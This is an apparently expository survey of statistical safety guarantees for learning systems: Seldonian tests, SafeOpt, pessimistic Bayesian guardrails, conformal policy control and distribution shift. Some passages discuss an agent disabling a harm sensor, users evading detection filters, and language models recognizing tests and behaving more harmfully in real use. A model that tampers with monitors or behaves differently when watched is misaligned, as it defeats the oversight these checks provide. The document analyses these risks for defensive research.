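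In *High-Confidence Policy Improvement from Human Feedback*, Tse, Thomas and Niekum (2025) developed a test that uses preference data. The user chooses an initial policy and δ, and the algorithm returns a policy that performs worse than the initial one with probability at most δ. This guarantee applies to the true reward, which nobody observes directly, rather than to a learned estimate of it. They tested the algorithm on simulated control tasks in Safety Gymnasium, so its value for language models remains to be shown.

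### Averages that hide rare harms

A limit on the average cost also does little to control tail risk. Suppose 95% of a model's responses have a cost of −10 and the other 5% have a cost of 20. The average is −8.5, so the model satisfies a tolerance of −7 even though one response in 20 is seriously harmful. More test data would not help, because the model is acceptable under this definition of g.

A batch of responses can be safe on average and still contain unsafe ones, so *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) tracks both the average cost and the number of responses in each batch of 128 with a cost above zero during training.

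*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) replaces the limit on the average cost with a condition on the whole distribution of costs. Under its method, RAD, the share of responses above any given cost should be no larger for the new model than for a reference model. This condition is called first-order stochastic dominance. The model in the example would fail it if only 1% of the reference model's responses had a cost above 10. A weighted version lets the user put more emphasis on the worst responses.

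Dominance would be hard to establish on held-out data. With 4,000 responses from each model and a total δ of 5%, the method behind Anderson's bound gives a margin of about 2.1 percentage points for each model's distribution. To pass at a given harm score, the new model's observed share of responses above that score would therefore have to be at least about 4.3 points lower than the reference model's. This is impossible at scores that fewer than 4.3% of the reference model's responses exceed, and the most severe harms are likely to be in that range. A limit on the share of responses above one particular score would be much easier to test.

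### Bounding the rate of harm directly

Other recent work counts harmful results instead of averaging scores. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) does this for a filter that protects a model against attacks. The filter is also a language model, and the algorithm chooses the written instructions for the filter. The risk is the share of attacks that the filter misses.

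The method closely resembles a Seldonian test of a fixed list of candidates. It computes a Clopper–Pearson bound on the missed-attack rate of each set of instructions and uses a union bound to cover the whole list. It selects the set that performs best on harmless inputs among those that meet the limit, and abstains if none meets it. An automatic rewriter can produce the candidates, provided it has no access to the data used to compute the bounds.

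If a developer tests a filter with 20 sets of instructions on 1,000 held-out attacks, and sets both the risk tolerance τ and the total failure probability δ at 5%, each set's bound may fail with probability 5%/20 = 0.25%. To pass with a given set, the filter can miss at most about 31 attacks, compared with 38 if the developer tested only one set. Testing 20 sets requires slightly better performance from each but gives the developer many more chances to find one that passes.

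*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) studies the probability that a model gives a harmful response to a single prompt. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that has produced many refusals can still produce a harmful answer. If a developer samples 10,000 responses and finds no harmful ones, the exact binomial upper bound on the probability of a harmful response is about 0.03%.

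The researchers' main contribution is a way to compute lower bounds when harmful responses are very rare. If the true probability of a harmful response is one in 100,000, then 10,000 samples have about a 90% chance of containing none, and the lower bound would be zero. Their algorithm instead searches the possible continuations of a response, starting with those more likely to become harmful, as judged from the model's internal features. Because a language model assigns a probability to every continuation, this search can find harmful responses and measure how likely they are without relying on them to appear in random samples.

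A lower bound on a model's risk can only justify rejecting the model, which it does when it exceeds τ. A developer could use such a bound to reject a model that passed an ordinary test only because its harmful responses were too rare to appear. However, the bound applies only to the prompt examined, while a Seldonian test usually concerns the average over all prompts. A model that responds harmfully half the time to one prompt in 1,000 and never to the others has an average harm rate of 0.05%.

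### What a developer would have to test

Chittepu and colleagues report experiments on research models, not on a product released after passing such a test. For a widely used product, the main difficulty is the number of responses it gives. If annotators found no harmful responses among 4,000, the harm rate could still be as high as about 0.075%. A model that gives 10 million responses a day could then produce about 7,500 harmful ones, even if its prompts were like those in the test.

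Reducing the bound to one in a million would require about 3 million responses with no harmful ones. Few developers could pay people to read that many, so an automatic judge would have to check most of them. If the judge is known to catch at least 80% of harmful responses and flags none of the 3 million, the bound rises only to about 1.25 per million.

But the judge's 80% catch rate has to hold for the harmful responses that this particular model produces. If the developer used the same judge in training, the training may have removed mostly the kinds of harm that the judge recognizes. If the judge catches only 5% of what remains, the same result would be compatible with 20 harmful responses per million. The developer could use a second judge only for the test, much as the algorithm keeps the held-out prompts out of the search. Measuring how much the second judge misses would still require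 a collection of harmful responses from the candidate, which is hard to gather if the model rarely produces them.

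## Testing single actions at the moment of choice

A policy that passes a Seldonian test can still choose a harmful action in a particular situation. An alternative is to check each action just before taking it and block it if an upper bound on its risk exceeds the tolerance.

A held-out sample contains many independent cases for judging a policy, but it is little help in judging a single action. A clinic, for example, has usually never given this dose to this patient in this condition, and the check is supposed to prevent the clinic from trying it to find out. The bound has to come from a model that predicts the harm of an untried action from the results of other actions, together with a measure of how wrong the prediction could be. The guarantee then depends on the model's assumptions as well as on the data.

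### A safe set that grows from a known start

SafeOpt is a family of algorithms for tuning a machine by trying out settings when a bad one could break the machine. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016) describe a version for robots in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* and test it on a quadrotor drone. An action is the choice of a setting a, and each setting has an unknown safety score that must be at least zero (the opposite sign convention from g). The score could be the drone's smallest distance from an obstacle during a flight, minus the distance the engineer requires.

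The algorithm models the score with a Gaussian process, a statistical model in which similar settings tend to have similar scores. For every setting, tried or not, this model gives an estimate μ(a) and a standard deviation σ(a), which is small close to settings the drone has already flown with and large far away from them. The lower bound on the score is

ℓ(a) = μ(a) − kσ(a),

where k is a multiplier. The procedure is:

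1. The engineer supplies at least one setting that is known to be safe.
2. The algorithm computes ℓ(a) for every setting in the current safe set.
3. It adds each setting a′ for which ℓ(a) − L × |a − a′| ≥ 0 for some a in the safe set. L is the fastest rate at which the score can change.
4. Within the enlarged set, it considers the settings that might perform best and those that might allow the set to grow further. It tries the most uncertain of these.
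5. It updates the model with the result and returns to step 2.

Suppose the score can change by at most 2 metres per unit of the setting, and the lower bound on the score at a setting of 1.0 is 0.6 metres. Every setting from 0.7 to 1.3 is then safe. If a flight at 1.3 gives a lower bound of 0.4 metres, the safe set extends to 1.5. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) does not use this limit on how fast the score can change, and accepts any setting whose own lower bound is high enough.

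The guarantee requires the right multiplier. Berkenkamp and colleagues use

k = B + 4R√(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ)),

where R limits the measurement noise and γ is the most information that the measurements so far could have provided. B is an upper limit on the function's norm, a number that is larger for functions that vary more strongly or more abruptly than the model expects. With this k, the true scores lie within k standard deviations of the estimates for all settings and all rounds at once, with probability at least 1 − δ. The algorithm therefore has at most a probability δ of ever trying an unsafe setting.

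It also comes close to the best performance among the settings it can safely reach, though it cannot reach a better setting that lies beyond an unsafe region. The initial setting has a role similar to that of the existing solution after No Solution Found (NSF), but the initial setting must actually be safe because every later judgement of safety depends on it.

### When the multiplier is a guess

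Most implementations do not use this formula. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) lists several that set k to a constant 2, 3 or 4, because the proven values are often too cautious to be useful. The paper tests k = 2 on 100 artificial functions, with 10,000 random datasets for each. On average, the true function fell outside the supposed confidence interval at one or more points in 2,727 of the 10,000 datasets, with large differences between functions.

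The researchers then ran SafeOpt itself 10,000 times on one such function. It tried an unsafe setting in 2,862 runs when k was 2, and in none when they set k with a valid formula, using a δ of 1% and the function's true norm.

The second result shows that the theory works, but the researchers knew the norm only because they had constructed the function themselves. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, argue that engineers currently cannot derive a limit on the norm from ordinary knowledge of a machine, and that too low a limit causes significant safety violations. Engineers also cannot tune k by trial and error, because the errors would be the accidents that SafeOpt is meant to prevent.

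Their own algorithm, LoSBO, avoids the norm altogether. If no measurement can be wrong by more than E, a measured score y at setting a guarantees a score of at least

y − E − L × |a − a′|

at any other setting a′. The Gaussian process then only guides the search, so a poor choice of k costs performance but not safety. The engineer still has to know L and E. These are at least physical quantities, such as how fast a clearance can shrink as a setting changes. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) keeps the norm but deliberately overestimates it from the data, and proves that the resulting algorithm is safe.

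### When the same action can have different outcomes

In SafeOpt, a setting is either safe or unsafe, and only the measurements are noisy. In medicine or windy weather, the same action may cause harm on one occasion and not on another. The algorithm in *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli, 2025) therefore accepts a way of controlling a system only if the lower confidence bound on the system's probability of being in the safe region is at least 1 − ε. Like a Seldonian constraint, and unlike SafeOpt, this test separates the tolerance, ε, from the probability that the confidence bound fails. The method needs a safe start and a limit on the norm, as SafeOpt does.

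It also requires a high probability that the system ends in a condition from which the experimenters can reset it. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) has a similar requirement for an agent moving through an uncertain environment. It adds a new state to the safe set only if the agent can get there from the current set and back without breaking the safety condition. Both requirements guard against actions that are harmless in themselves but lead to states with no safe way out.

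### The most pessimistic plausible theory

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) considers a much more general model than a Gaussian process, which describes smooth functions of a few settings. The model is a list of complete theories of how the world works, each of which gives a probability of harm for any action in any situation. Each theory starts with a prior probability. Bayes' rule then raises the probability of the theories that predicted the data well and lowers that of the others, giving each theory's posterior probability.

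The simplest estimate of an action's risk is the average of the theories' predictions, weighted by their posterior probabilities. This average can be far too low if the true theory is one of the less probable ones. Bengio and colleagues instead use the highest risk predicted by any theory that is still plausible. They rank the theories from most to least probable and keep each theory whose posterior probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it.

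Suppose four theories remain, and the tolerance is 2%.

| Theory | Posterior probability | Predicted risk of the action | Kept with α at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.1% | yes |
| 2 | 30% | 1% | yes |
| 3 | 9% | 4% | yes |
| 4 | 1% | 50% | no |

The weighted average is about 1.2%, so a check based on it would allow the action. The actual check uses the highest prediction among the plausible theories, which is 4%, so it blocks the action. If α were 0.5%, theory 4 would also count as plausible and the bound would rise to 50%.

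The main result says how small α has to be. If

α < δ × (prior probability of the true theory),

then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true risk is no higher than the bound for every action, in every situation and at every time.

The proof resembles the argument behind the betting bounds. When the true theory generates the data, one divided by its posterior probability does not rise on average, like a gambler's money in a fair or unfavourable game. The probability that this quantity ever grows by a factor of 1/δ is at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior never falls below δ times its prior. It then always exceeds α, so the true theory stays on the plausible list, and the highest prediction on that list is at least as high as the true theory's.

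The data need not be independent, which matters because an agent's earlier actions influence what it observes later. A second result requires independent data but no α. Its bound is the risk predicted by the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted risk. Once the true theory is the most probable, any theory with a higher product must predict a higher risk, so the bound is valid. The true theory is certain to become the most probable eventually, but nobody can tell from the data whether it has yet.

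Both results assume that the true theory is on the list and has a prior probability above zero. The first also requires the user to know roughly how large that prior is. If the prior is one in 1,000 and δ is 5%, α must be below one in 20,000, so a theory with very little support in the data can block an action.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested these checks on a bandit, a problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among actions with unknown rewards. Each of the ten actions had ten features with a value of 0 or 1. A hidden list of ten zeros and ones determined which features added to the average reward. The agent started with 1,024 theories about this list, all equally probable. If a reward exceeded a threshold, the bandit exploded and the episode ended, so the most rewarding actions were the most dangerous. An episode also ended after 25 steps or if the check rejected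 every action.

The researchers ran 10,000 episodes for each check, with several tolerances. With α close to 0, the check based on the plausible theories blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it rarely blocked anything and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values of α, it did about as well as the simple weighted average, though it sometimes had more explosions and less reward. The check for independent data was about as cautious as the first check with a low α.

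With 1,024 equally probable theories, the theorem gives no guarantee once α reaches 1/1,024, or about 0.1%. At the lower values of α, where the guarantee holds, the agent can do almost nothing. The experiment therefore shows the bound's drawback more clearly than its usefulness.

Counting how often such a bound is valid is not enough. With a large α, the bound was above the true risk for most actions, but these were mostly harmless actions, where an error would have mattered least. For actions with a true risk of 50%, the bound was usually too low.

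### From the theorem to a working guardrail

No computer could list every theory of the real world, so Bengio and colleagues suggest training neural networks to approximate the posterior and search for the pessimistic theory. But a network can make errors that the theorem does not cover. They also ask how to ensure that the agent proposing the actions has not learned to exploit those errors. Another open problem is how to limit how many harmless actions the check blocks.

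The way the system records harm creates a different difficulty. One theory might predict when harm occurs, and another when a sensor will record it. Both fit the data equally well while the sensor works. If the agent disables the sensor, the data will favour the second theory, which then predicts no harm. With a small enough α, however, both theories very probably remain plausible until the sensor first fails. If the first theory counts tampering with the sensor as harm, the check can block the first attempt to tamper.

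*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a system called Scientist AI that would reject another AI's proposed actions and answers if their estimated probability of harm exceeded a threshold. It would also reject questions whose premise is nearly impossible, because the probability of harm given an impossible event is undefined.

### Limiting the departure from a trusted policy

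Conformal Policy Control, the method of Prinster and colleagues, needs no theory of which actions are harmful. It starts from a trusted policy whose average loss is within the tolerance, and a new policy that someone has optimized for reward. It then limits how much more often the new policy may choose any action than the trusted one does:

π_limited(a|x) ∝ min(π_new(a|x), β × π_trusted(a|x)).

The symbol ∝ means the method rescales the results so that the probabilities add up to 1. A small β gives the trusted policy and a large β gives the new one.

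In the earlier dosing example, the clinic's current policy gives 20% of patients the high dose, and the new policy would give it to 60%. Low blood sugar follows 5% of low doses and 10% of high doses.

| β | Patients on the high dose | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% | 6.0% |
| 1 | 33% | 6.7% |
| 1.5 | 43% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 60% | 8.0% |

With a tolerance of 7%, a clinic that knew these risks could set β to about 1.33. It could enforce the limit by letting the new policy propose a dose and accepting a proposed high dose only 44% of the time. After a rejection, the policy proposes again.

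In practice the clinic has to choose β from recorded outcomes, and the method for this extends conformal risk control. In its basic form, conformal risk control chooses a setting that can only reduce the loss as it becomes more cautious. It takes the least cautious setting for which

(sum of the losses in n recorded cases + B) / (n + 1) ≤ τ,

where B is the largest possible loss. The next case is as likely as any of the recorded ones to be the worst, so the formula includes it and assumes that its loss is B. The expected loss in the next case is then at most τ.

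This standard is easier to meet than a Seldonian one. With 99 recorded cases of a yes/no harm and a tolerance of 5%, conformal risk control accepts a setting that caused 4 harms, because (4 + 1)/100 is 5%. A Seldonian test of a single candidate, using the exact binomial bound at 95% confidence, would accept it only if it caused at most 1 harm.

Prinster and colleagues had to change the method because a larger β does not always mean a higher risk. Their algorithm starts from the smallest β, reweights the recorded losses by importance sampling, adds a worst-case loss for the next case, and stops at the first β that fails. Without this rule, it could jump to a much larger β that looked acceptable by luck. The expected loss is then at most

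τ + max(τ, B − τ) × ε,

where ε is the average relative change in the chosen β when one record is replaced by another. The extra term can be important for small tolerances. With τ at 5%, B at 1 and ε at 2%, the limit is 6.9%.

The theorem also assumes exact weights, which would take far too long to compute after several rounds of improvement. The researchers approximate them, so the guarantee holds only approximately for the algorithm they ran.

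### Experiments with Conformal Policy Control

The researchers tested the full method on three kinds of problem. In the first, a learner chose which records to add to its training data, and some records were forbidden. The method kept the violation rate at the tolerance of 20% on all three datasets, and in some cases the model predicted better than it did without the limit.

The second problem was an artificial version of protein design. A small language model proposed sequences of 32 symbols, many of which were infeasible. Without a limit, the share of infeasible proposals quickly rose above 80%. Tolerances above 60% gave slightly better final sequences than no limit, probably because the model wasted fewer trials.

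In the third experiment, a standard optimization method searched for the highest point of a function with unknown forbidden regions. At all three levels of randomness tested, it broke the constraint more often than the 40% tolerance allowed. With Conformal Policy Control, its violation rate stayed well below 40%, and it found solutions that were as good or slightly better.

A separate experiment used only the extension of conformal risk control, without the limit on a policy, to remove doubtful claims from a language model's answers to medical questions. Over 25 random splits of the data, the share of false claims among those kept stayed within each tolerance, and the method kept at least as many true claims as the competing methods.

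These experiments support the claim that limiting risk need not reduce performance. But the harms in them were mostly wasted trials, for which a tolerance of 20% to 60% makes sense. The experiments provide little evidence about tolerances of 1% or less, where a single worst-case loss takes up much of the allowance.

### Certifying and regulating

Prinster and colleagues distinguish certifying a solution, as a Seldonian test does, from regulating one. Conformal Policy Control can mix a policy that would fail that test with enough of the trusted policy to make the result acceptable. A clinic whose dosing policy is too aggressive could still use part of it.

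The two methods overlap, since a Seldonian algorithm could build the same limited policies, choose β using D₁, and test the result on D₂. The 2015 algorithm for policy improvement already searched mixtures of an old and a new policy. Conformal Policy Control adds a way to choose β without setting data aside for a separate test, but its guarantee is only about the average.

The method accepts or rejects one proposed action at a time without judging whether that action is harmful. It rejects actions that the trusted policy rarely takes, including harmless ones, and accepts harmful actions that the trusted policy takes often. The researchers say their guarantee is less informative about a particular action in a particular context.

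### Does the guarantee cover the action taken?

An agent usually checks several actions and takes the one with the highest expected reward among those that pass. If each action's bound may fail with probability δ, the agent can end up favouring an action that passed by mistake. The same problem can arise when an algorithm tests many solutions on the same data.

| Check | Guarantee | Does it cover the best-rewarded action that passes? |
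|---|---|---|
| Separate bound for each action | Each bound is valid with probability at least 1 − δ | No, unless the actions share one δ |
| SafeOpt | No unsafe setting in any round, with probability at least 1 − δ | Yes |
| Most pessimistic plausible theory | All bounds are valid at all times, with probability at least 1 − δ | Yes |
| Weighted average of theories | The risk is within the tolerance according to the agent's beliefs | Yes, if the prior is right |
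| Conformal Policy Control | The average loss is close to or below the tolerance | No, unless the choice is part of the limited policy |

The bounds in SafeOpt and in the theorem of Bengio and colleagues hold for all actions at once, so their guarantees cover any action the agent chooses, whatever the reason for choosing it, including reward. *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2020) relies on this. After an initial period of random choices from a known safe set, its algorithm always takes the action in the estimated safe set with the highest upper bound on reward.

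The weighted average is the agent's belief about an action's risk. If every action that passes has a believed risk of at most 2%, the action the agent picks does too, because picking it for its reward adds no evidence about harm. But if the prior is wrong, the agent will underestimate some risks, and seeking reward may lead it to pick those actions, as in the bandit that exploded when rewards were high.

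The guarantee of Conformal Policy Control applies to an action drawn at random from the limited policy. An agent that draws ten actions and takes the one with the highest reward is following a different policy, which may choose risky actions much more often. To keep the guarantee, the user would have to include this selection step in the new policy before the method chooses β, and know the resulting probability of each action.

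### How small risks add up

A low risk per action can still mean a high risk for a whole deployment. If each action has a 0.1% chance of causing harm and the outcomes are independent, the chance of at least one harm in 1,000 actions is

1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 63%.

The bandit experiment shows the same effect. One check used the true risk of every action, so it made no errors. Explosions were still frequent with a tolerance of 10% per action, because 25 actions at that risk would have about a 93% chance of causing at least one explosion.

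The user should therefore start from a tolerance for the whole deployment and work backwards. To keep the chance of any harm in 1,000 actions to 5%, it is enough to limit the risk of each action, given everything that has happened before it, to

5% / 1,000 = 0.005%.

This follows from the union bound and holds whether or not the outcomes are independent. If harms tend to occur together, for instance because they share a cause, the true chance of at least one is lower. Either way, the expected number of harms is one per 1,000 actions at a risk of 0.1% each.

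The limit can differ between actions. An agent could start with a total allowance of 5% and subtract the upper bound on each action's risk. Eight actions at 0.5% each would use 4%, leaving 1%, which is enough for 1,000 routine actions at 0.001% each. When the allowance runs out, the agent has to stop or return to a default whose risk the user has accepted separately. If the bounds hold for all actions and times at once with probability 1 − δ, the chance of any harm from the checked actions is at most the allowance plus δ. If each action had a separate bound, the user would also have to divide δ among the actions.

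*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) sets two separate thresholds for a system that answers questions. The system withholds an answer if releasing it, rather than staying silent, would raise the log-odds of harm by more than the first threshold. (Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, which are the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't.) The second threshold limits the remaining risk of the whole deployment. The paper notes that the per-answer threshold needs separate analysis where staying silent is itself risky.

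Risk can add up within a single action too. Brogat-Motte and colleagues define safety as a high probability of being in the safe region at each moment, which is weaker than a high probability of never leaving it. For example, if a different 1% of a drone's flights were outside the region at each of ten moments, the drone would have a 99% chance of being inside at each moment, but 10% of its flights would leave the region. A Seldonian constraint on a policy can avoid this problem by counting a harm if it occurs at any time in a recorded history, such as a patient's day.

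Tolerances this small are very hard to verify. To confirm with 95% confidence that a risk is at most 0.005%, using the exact binomial bound, a user would need about 60,000 cases with no harm. Few users could collect that many for one kind of action, so an estimate of such a low risk depends almost entirely on the assumptions of the model used in the check.

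## Conditions the guarantee depends on

A safety test on held-out data needs no model of the world, but its guarantee depends on assumptions about where the data come from and how people use them. The algorithm cannot check most of these assumptions. If one of them is false, the algorithm may still return the candidate instead of No Solution Found (NSF), and the true probability of failure can be far above δ.

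### When the population changes

The proof assumes that the held-out cases come from the same population as the cases the solution will be used on. Suppose a hospital's tumour classifier misses 2% of malignant tumours in patients under 60 and 10% in older patients. The held-out data contain 1,000 malignant tumours, 200 of them in older patients, and the classifier misses 36. With τ and δ both at 5%, the t-test's upper bound is 4.6%, so the classifier passes. If older patients later account for half of the malignant tumours, the miss rate rises to 6%, which is above τ.

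Giguere, Metevier and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Guarantees Under Demographic Shift*, developed a test that accounts for this kind of change. They assume that the shares of the demographic groups may change but that each group stays the same internally. Their algorithms, called Shifty, apply importance sampling to people instead of actions, weighting each held-out case by its group's future share divided by that group's share in the data.

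| Age group | Tumours | Misses | Weight | Weighted misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 60 | 800 | 16 | 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 | 10 |
| 60 or over | 200 | 20 | 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 | 50 |
| Total | 1,000 | 36 | | 60 |

The weighted total gives the correct future rate of 6%, and the algorithm needs no data from the future population. The constraint may cover only some people, such as those with malignant tumours. If the user then knows only the shares in the whole population, the algorithm uses the training data to convert them into shares among the people the constraint covers.

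Users rarely know the future shares exactly, so they can give a range for each group. The algorithm searches these ranges for the mix with the highest upper bound and tests that bound. Suppose the hospital expects older patients to account for between 20% and 30% of tumours. The worst mix has an estimated miss rate of 4.4%, but its upper bound is 5.6%, which exceeds the tolerance, so the algorithm returns No Solution Found (NSF). The hospital would need data on about 4,200 tumours to pass at the same observed rates.

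Giguere and colleagues tested Shifty on the Brazilian student data and on US census records. The census test used a fairness constraint on race and changed the proportions of men and women. Existing algorithms, including ordinary Seldonian ones, sometimes returned models that were unfair after the demographic shift, while Shifty's models stayed fair. Buchner, Schutte and colleagues, in *[Re] Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*, repeated the experiments with the original code. Their results supported the fairness guarantee, but they could not confirm the claim that Shifty loses no accuracy.

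In these experiments, the researchers created the shifts by resampling a fixed population, so the assumptions were true by design. Real shifts may violate them. For example, if the hospital buys a new scanner that blurs the images of older patients, the miss rate within that group rises, and reweighting by age does not correct for it.

Some constraints still hold without adjustment after the population changes. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) considers a disease that becomes more common in one group, while the distribution of the model's inputs stays the same among the group's sick members and among its healthy members. The false positive and false negative rates then stay the same, so a guarantee about those rates still holds exactly. A limit on the share of people with a positive prediction can fail because there are now more sick people to detect.

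Other methods assume less about the type of change but require a limit on its size. *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (2022) bounds how much a model's unfairness can increase if the new population differs from the old one by no more than a stated amount. Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, derive guarantees that hold across a range of demographic mixes. The user still has to choose the limit or the range, and cannot use the old data to check whether the choice was right.

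The problem is harder for language models because some users deliberately change their behaviour. Chittepu and colleagues state that their guarantee assumes the same distribution of prompts in training and deployment. They warn that harmful prompts that were once rare may become common, and that users may rephrase their requests to evade detection. In the earlier example, the model responds harmfully half the time to a kind of prompt that makes up one in 1,000, so its harm rate is 0.05%. If people share the prompts that succeed and this kind grows to one in 50, the rate rises to 1%.

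### When the environment changes over time

Averages over past data can also hide a trend. If a policy harmed 2%, 3%, 4% and 5% of patients in four successive quarters, its average harm rate is 3.5%, so with enough data the policy would pass a test with a tolerance of 5%. A straight line through the four rates predicts 6% for the next quarter.

Chandak, Jordan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs*, replaced the average with a forecast. Their algorithm, SPIN, replaces an existing policy only if the evidence shows that the new one will perform at least as well in a chosen future episode. An episode might be one day of treatment. The safety test has four steps:

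1. For each past episode in the test data, importance sampling estimates how well the candidate would have performed.
2. A regression fits a smooth curve to these estimates and extends it to the future episode.
3. A procedure called the wild bootstrap measures the uncertainty of the forecast. It keeps the size of each regression error but gives it a random sign, refits the curve, and repeats this many times.
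4. The algorithm does the same for the existing policy. It accepts the candidate only if the lower bound on the candidate's performance is above the upper bound on the existing policy's, with half the allowed failure probability for each bound.

This requires performance to follow a smooth curve that the regression can represent. Without some such assumption, no amount of past data could be used to bound future performance. Chandak and colleagues considered the weaker assumption that the environment changes only a little between episodes, but it gives very loose limits on how much performance can change. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1 and lose 1% of their weight with each step into the future, so an episode's total is between −100 and 100. If the probabilities of the next state can change by a total of 0.001 between episodes, the paper's formula limits the change in expected performance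 only to 9.9 points per episode, about a twentieth of the range.

The table shows how often SPIN and the other methods violated the safety requirement in a simulated recommendation system where a user's interests changed with the seasons. The allowed rate was 5%.

| Speed of change | Forecast without a safety test | Safety test that ignores change | SPIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
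| 1 | 37.6% | 19.8% | 4.7% |
| 2 | 40.2% | 15.3% | 6.4% |
| 3 | 38.6% | 11.9% | 6.6% |

The ordinary safety test did worst when the change was slow. Fast change made the estimates noisier, which widened the bounds, so the test rejected more candidates and the old policy stayed in use. Slow change made the bounds wrong but left them narrow. Ignoring a gradual trend may therefore be riskier than ignoring an obvious one.

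SPIN came much closer to the allowed rate but exceeded it at the two higher speeds. Its guarantee is exact only in the limit of unlimited data, so the method is quasi-Seldonian. When nothing was changing, SPIN's average improvement over the existing policy was 0.62, compared with 0.85 for the ordinary test, but SPIN improved more at all three speeds of change. In a second experiment, on simulated diabetes patients whose sensitivity to insulin varied, performance did not follow the assumed kind of curve, but SPIN's failure rate stayed near 5%.

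SPIN does not cover sudden changes in the environment, such as physical damage to a robot. It also assumes that the policy's own actions do not cause the environment to change. A recommendation system that gradually alters its users' tastes would violate this assumption.

The existing policy can also get worse over time. SPIN forecasts that policy's performance but only compares the candidate with it, so if both are getting worse, SPIN can accept a candidate that is getting worse more slowly.

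### When a system can recognize a test

Unlike a regression line or a dosing formula, a language model may treat test cases differently from real cases, because it can respond to signs that someone is testing it.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 language models can tell tests from real use. The models read 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and answered up to five questions about where each one came from. The researchers scored the answers by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real interaction. Guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model from each of the three commercial developers scored higher than its predecessors. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a simple classifier trained on models'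 internal activations also separated test prompts from deployment prompts, with an AUROC above 0.7 in all six models studied.

The evidence is mixed on whether models that can recognize a test act on that recognition. Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which researchers altered the internal signals linked to test awareness and the models' safety-related behaviour changed. They also report that, according to Anthropic, its model Claude Sonnet 4.5's stated awareness of being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training. By contrast, *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study in which only five of 25 models showed a compliance gap of more than 1%, and another in which models' stated awareness had little effect on their behaviour.

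*Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) points out that a model's behaviour in benchmarks and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke harmful behaviour) is weaker evidence about deployment if the model acts differently in the two settings. By the same argument, the upper bound from a Seldonian test could be valid for the model's risk during the test but far too low for its risk in deployment.

Suppose a model responds harmfully in 0.1% of the interactions it takes for tests and in 3% of those it takes for real. It judges correctly 90% of the time in both settings. Its harm rate is then

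0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 3% = 0.39% under test, and

0.1 × 0.1% + 0.9 × 3% = 2.71% in use.

With 4,000 test prompts, about 16 responses would be harmful and the exact binomial upper bound would be about 0.6%, so the model would pass with a tolerance of 1%. More test prompts would only bring the bound closer to 0.39%.

Test recognition is another way that test data can differ from deployment data, and the best fix is to make test inputs indistinguishable from real ones. If the developer draws the test prompts at random from real traffic and keeps everything else the model receives the same, the model has no way to tell the two apart. It may still judge some prompts to be tests, but it will do so equally often in testing and deployment, so its harm rate will be the same in both.

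Long conversations make this difficult. A developer can remove the last response from a real conversation with an older model and have the candidate write a new one, but the older model still wrote the earlier responses. In real use, the candidate would have written those too. Li and colleagues found that the identity of the model that wrote a transcript affected how test-like it seemed, even after they had regenerated up to nine of its last messages.

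Agents that act in the world are even harder to test this way, because a developer cannot let an untested agent delete real files or send real payments. The test has to simulate the consequences, and the simulation may contain clues that it is not real. Li and colleagues note that a model may behave well because it is under test, or badly because it has noticed that its actions have no real consequences. In the second case, the test overstates the risk, which leads to unnecessary NSFs rather than unsafe models.

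### When the constraint measures the wrong harm

A learned cost model can misjudge harm, but even a perfectly accurate measurement can miss the harm that matters if it comes too early.

Suppose a bank approves loans for half the applicants in each of two groups, which satisfies a common definition of fairness. A loan raises a borrower's savings rate by 2 points if the borrower repays it and lowers it by 6 points otherwise. In group A, 70% of borrowers repay, so the average effect is

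0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 6 = −0.4 points.

In group B, 90% repay, and the average effect is +1.2 points. The approval rates are equal, but two years later the borrowers in group A are worse off than if the bank had turned them down.

Weber, Metevier and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees*, built an algorithm, ELF, that puts the later effect into the constraint. The user needs past records that show each person's features, the old classifier's prediction and the eventual outcome, such as the savings rate after two years. The constraint function is

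g(θ) = τ − E[later outcome under θ | group],

where τ is now the lowest acceptable average outcome instead of a limit on harm. ELF treats each prediction as an action and uses importance sampling to estimate what a new classifier would have caused. It then applies the usual safety test. The bank does not need a theory of how loans affect savings.

The support condition for importance sampling still applies, so the old classifier must have made some of its predictions at random. ELF also assumes that a prediction affects a person in the same way whichever classifier made it. That assumption could fail if the new classifier approved many more loans in one neighbourhood and pushed up house prices there, because a loan would then buy less.

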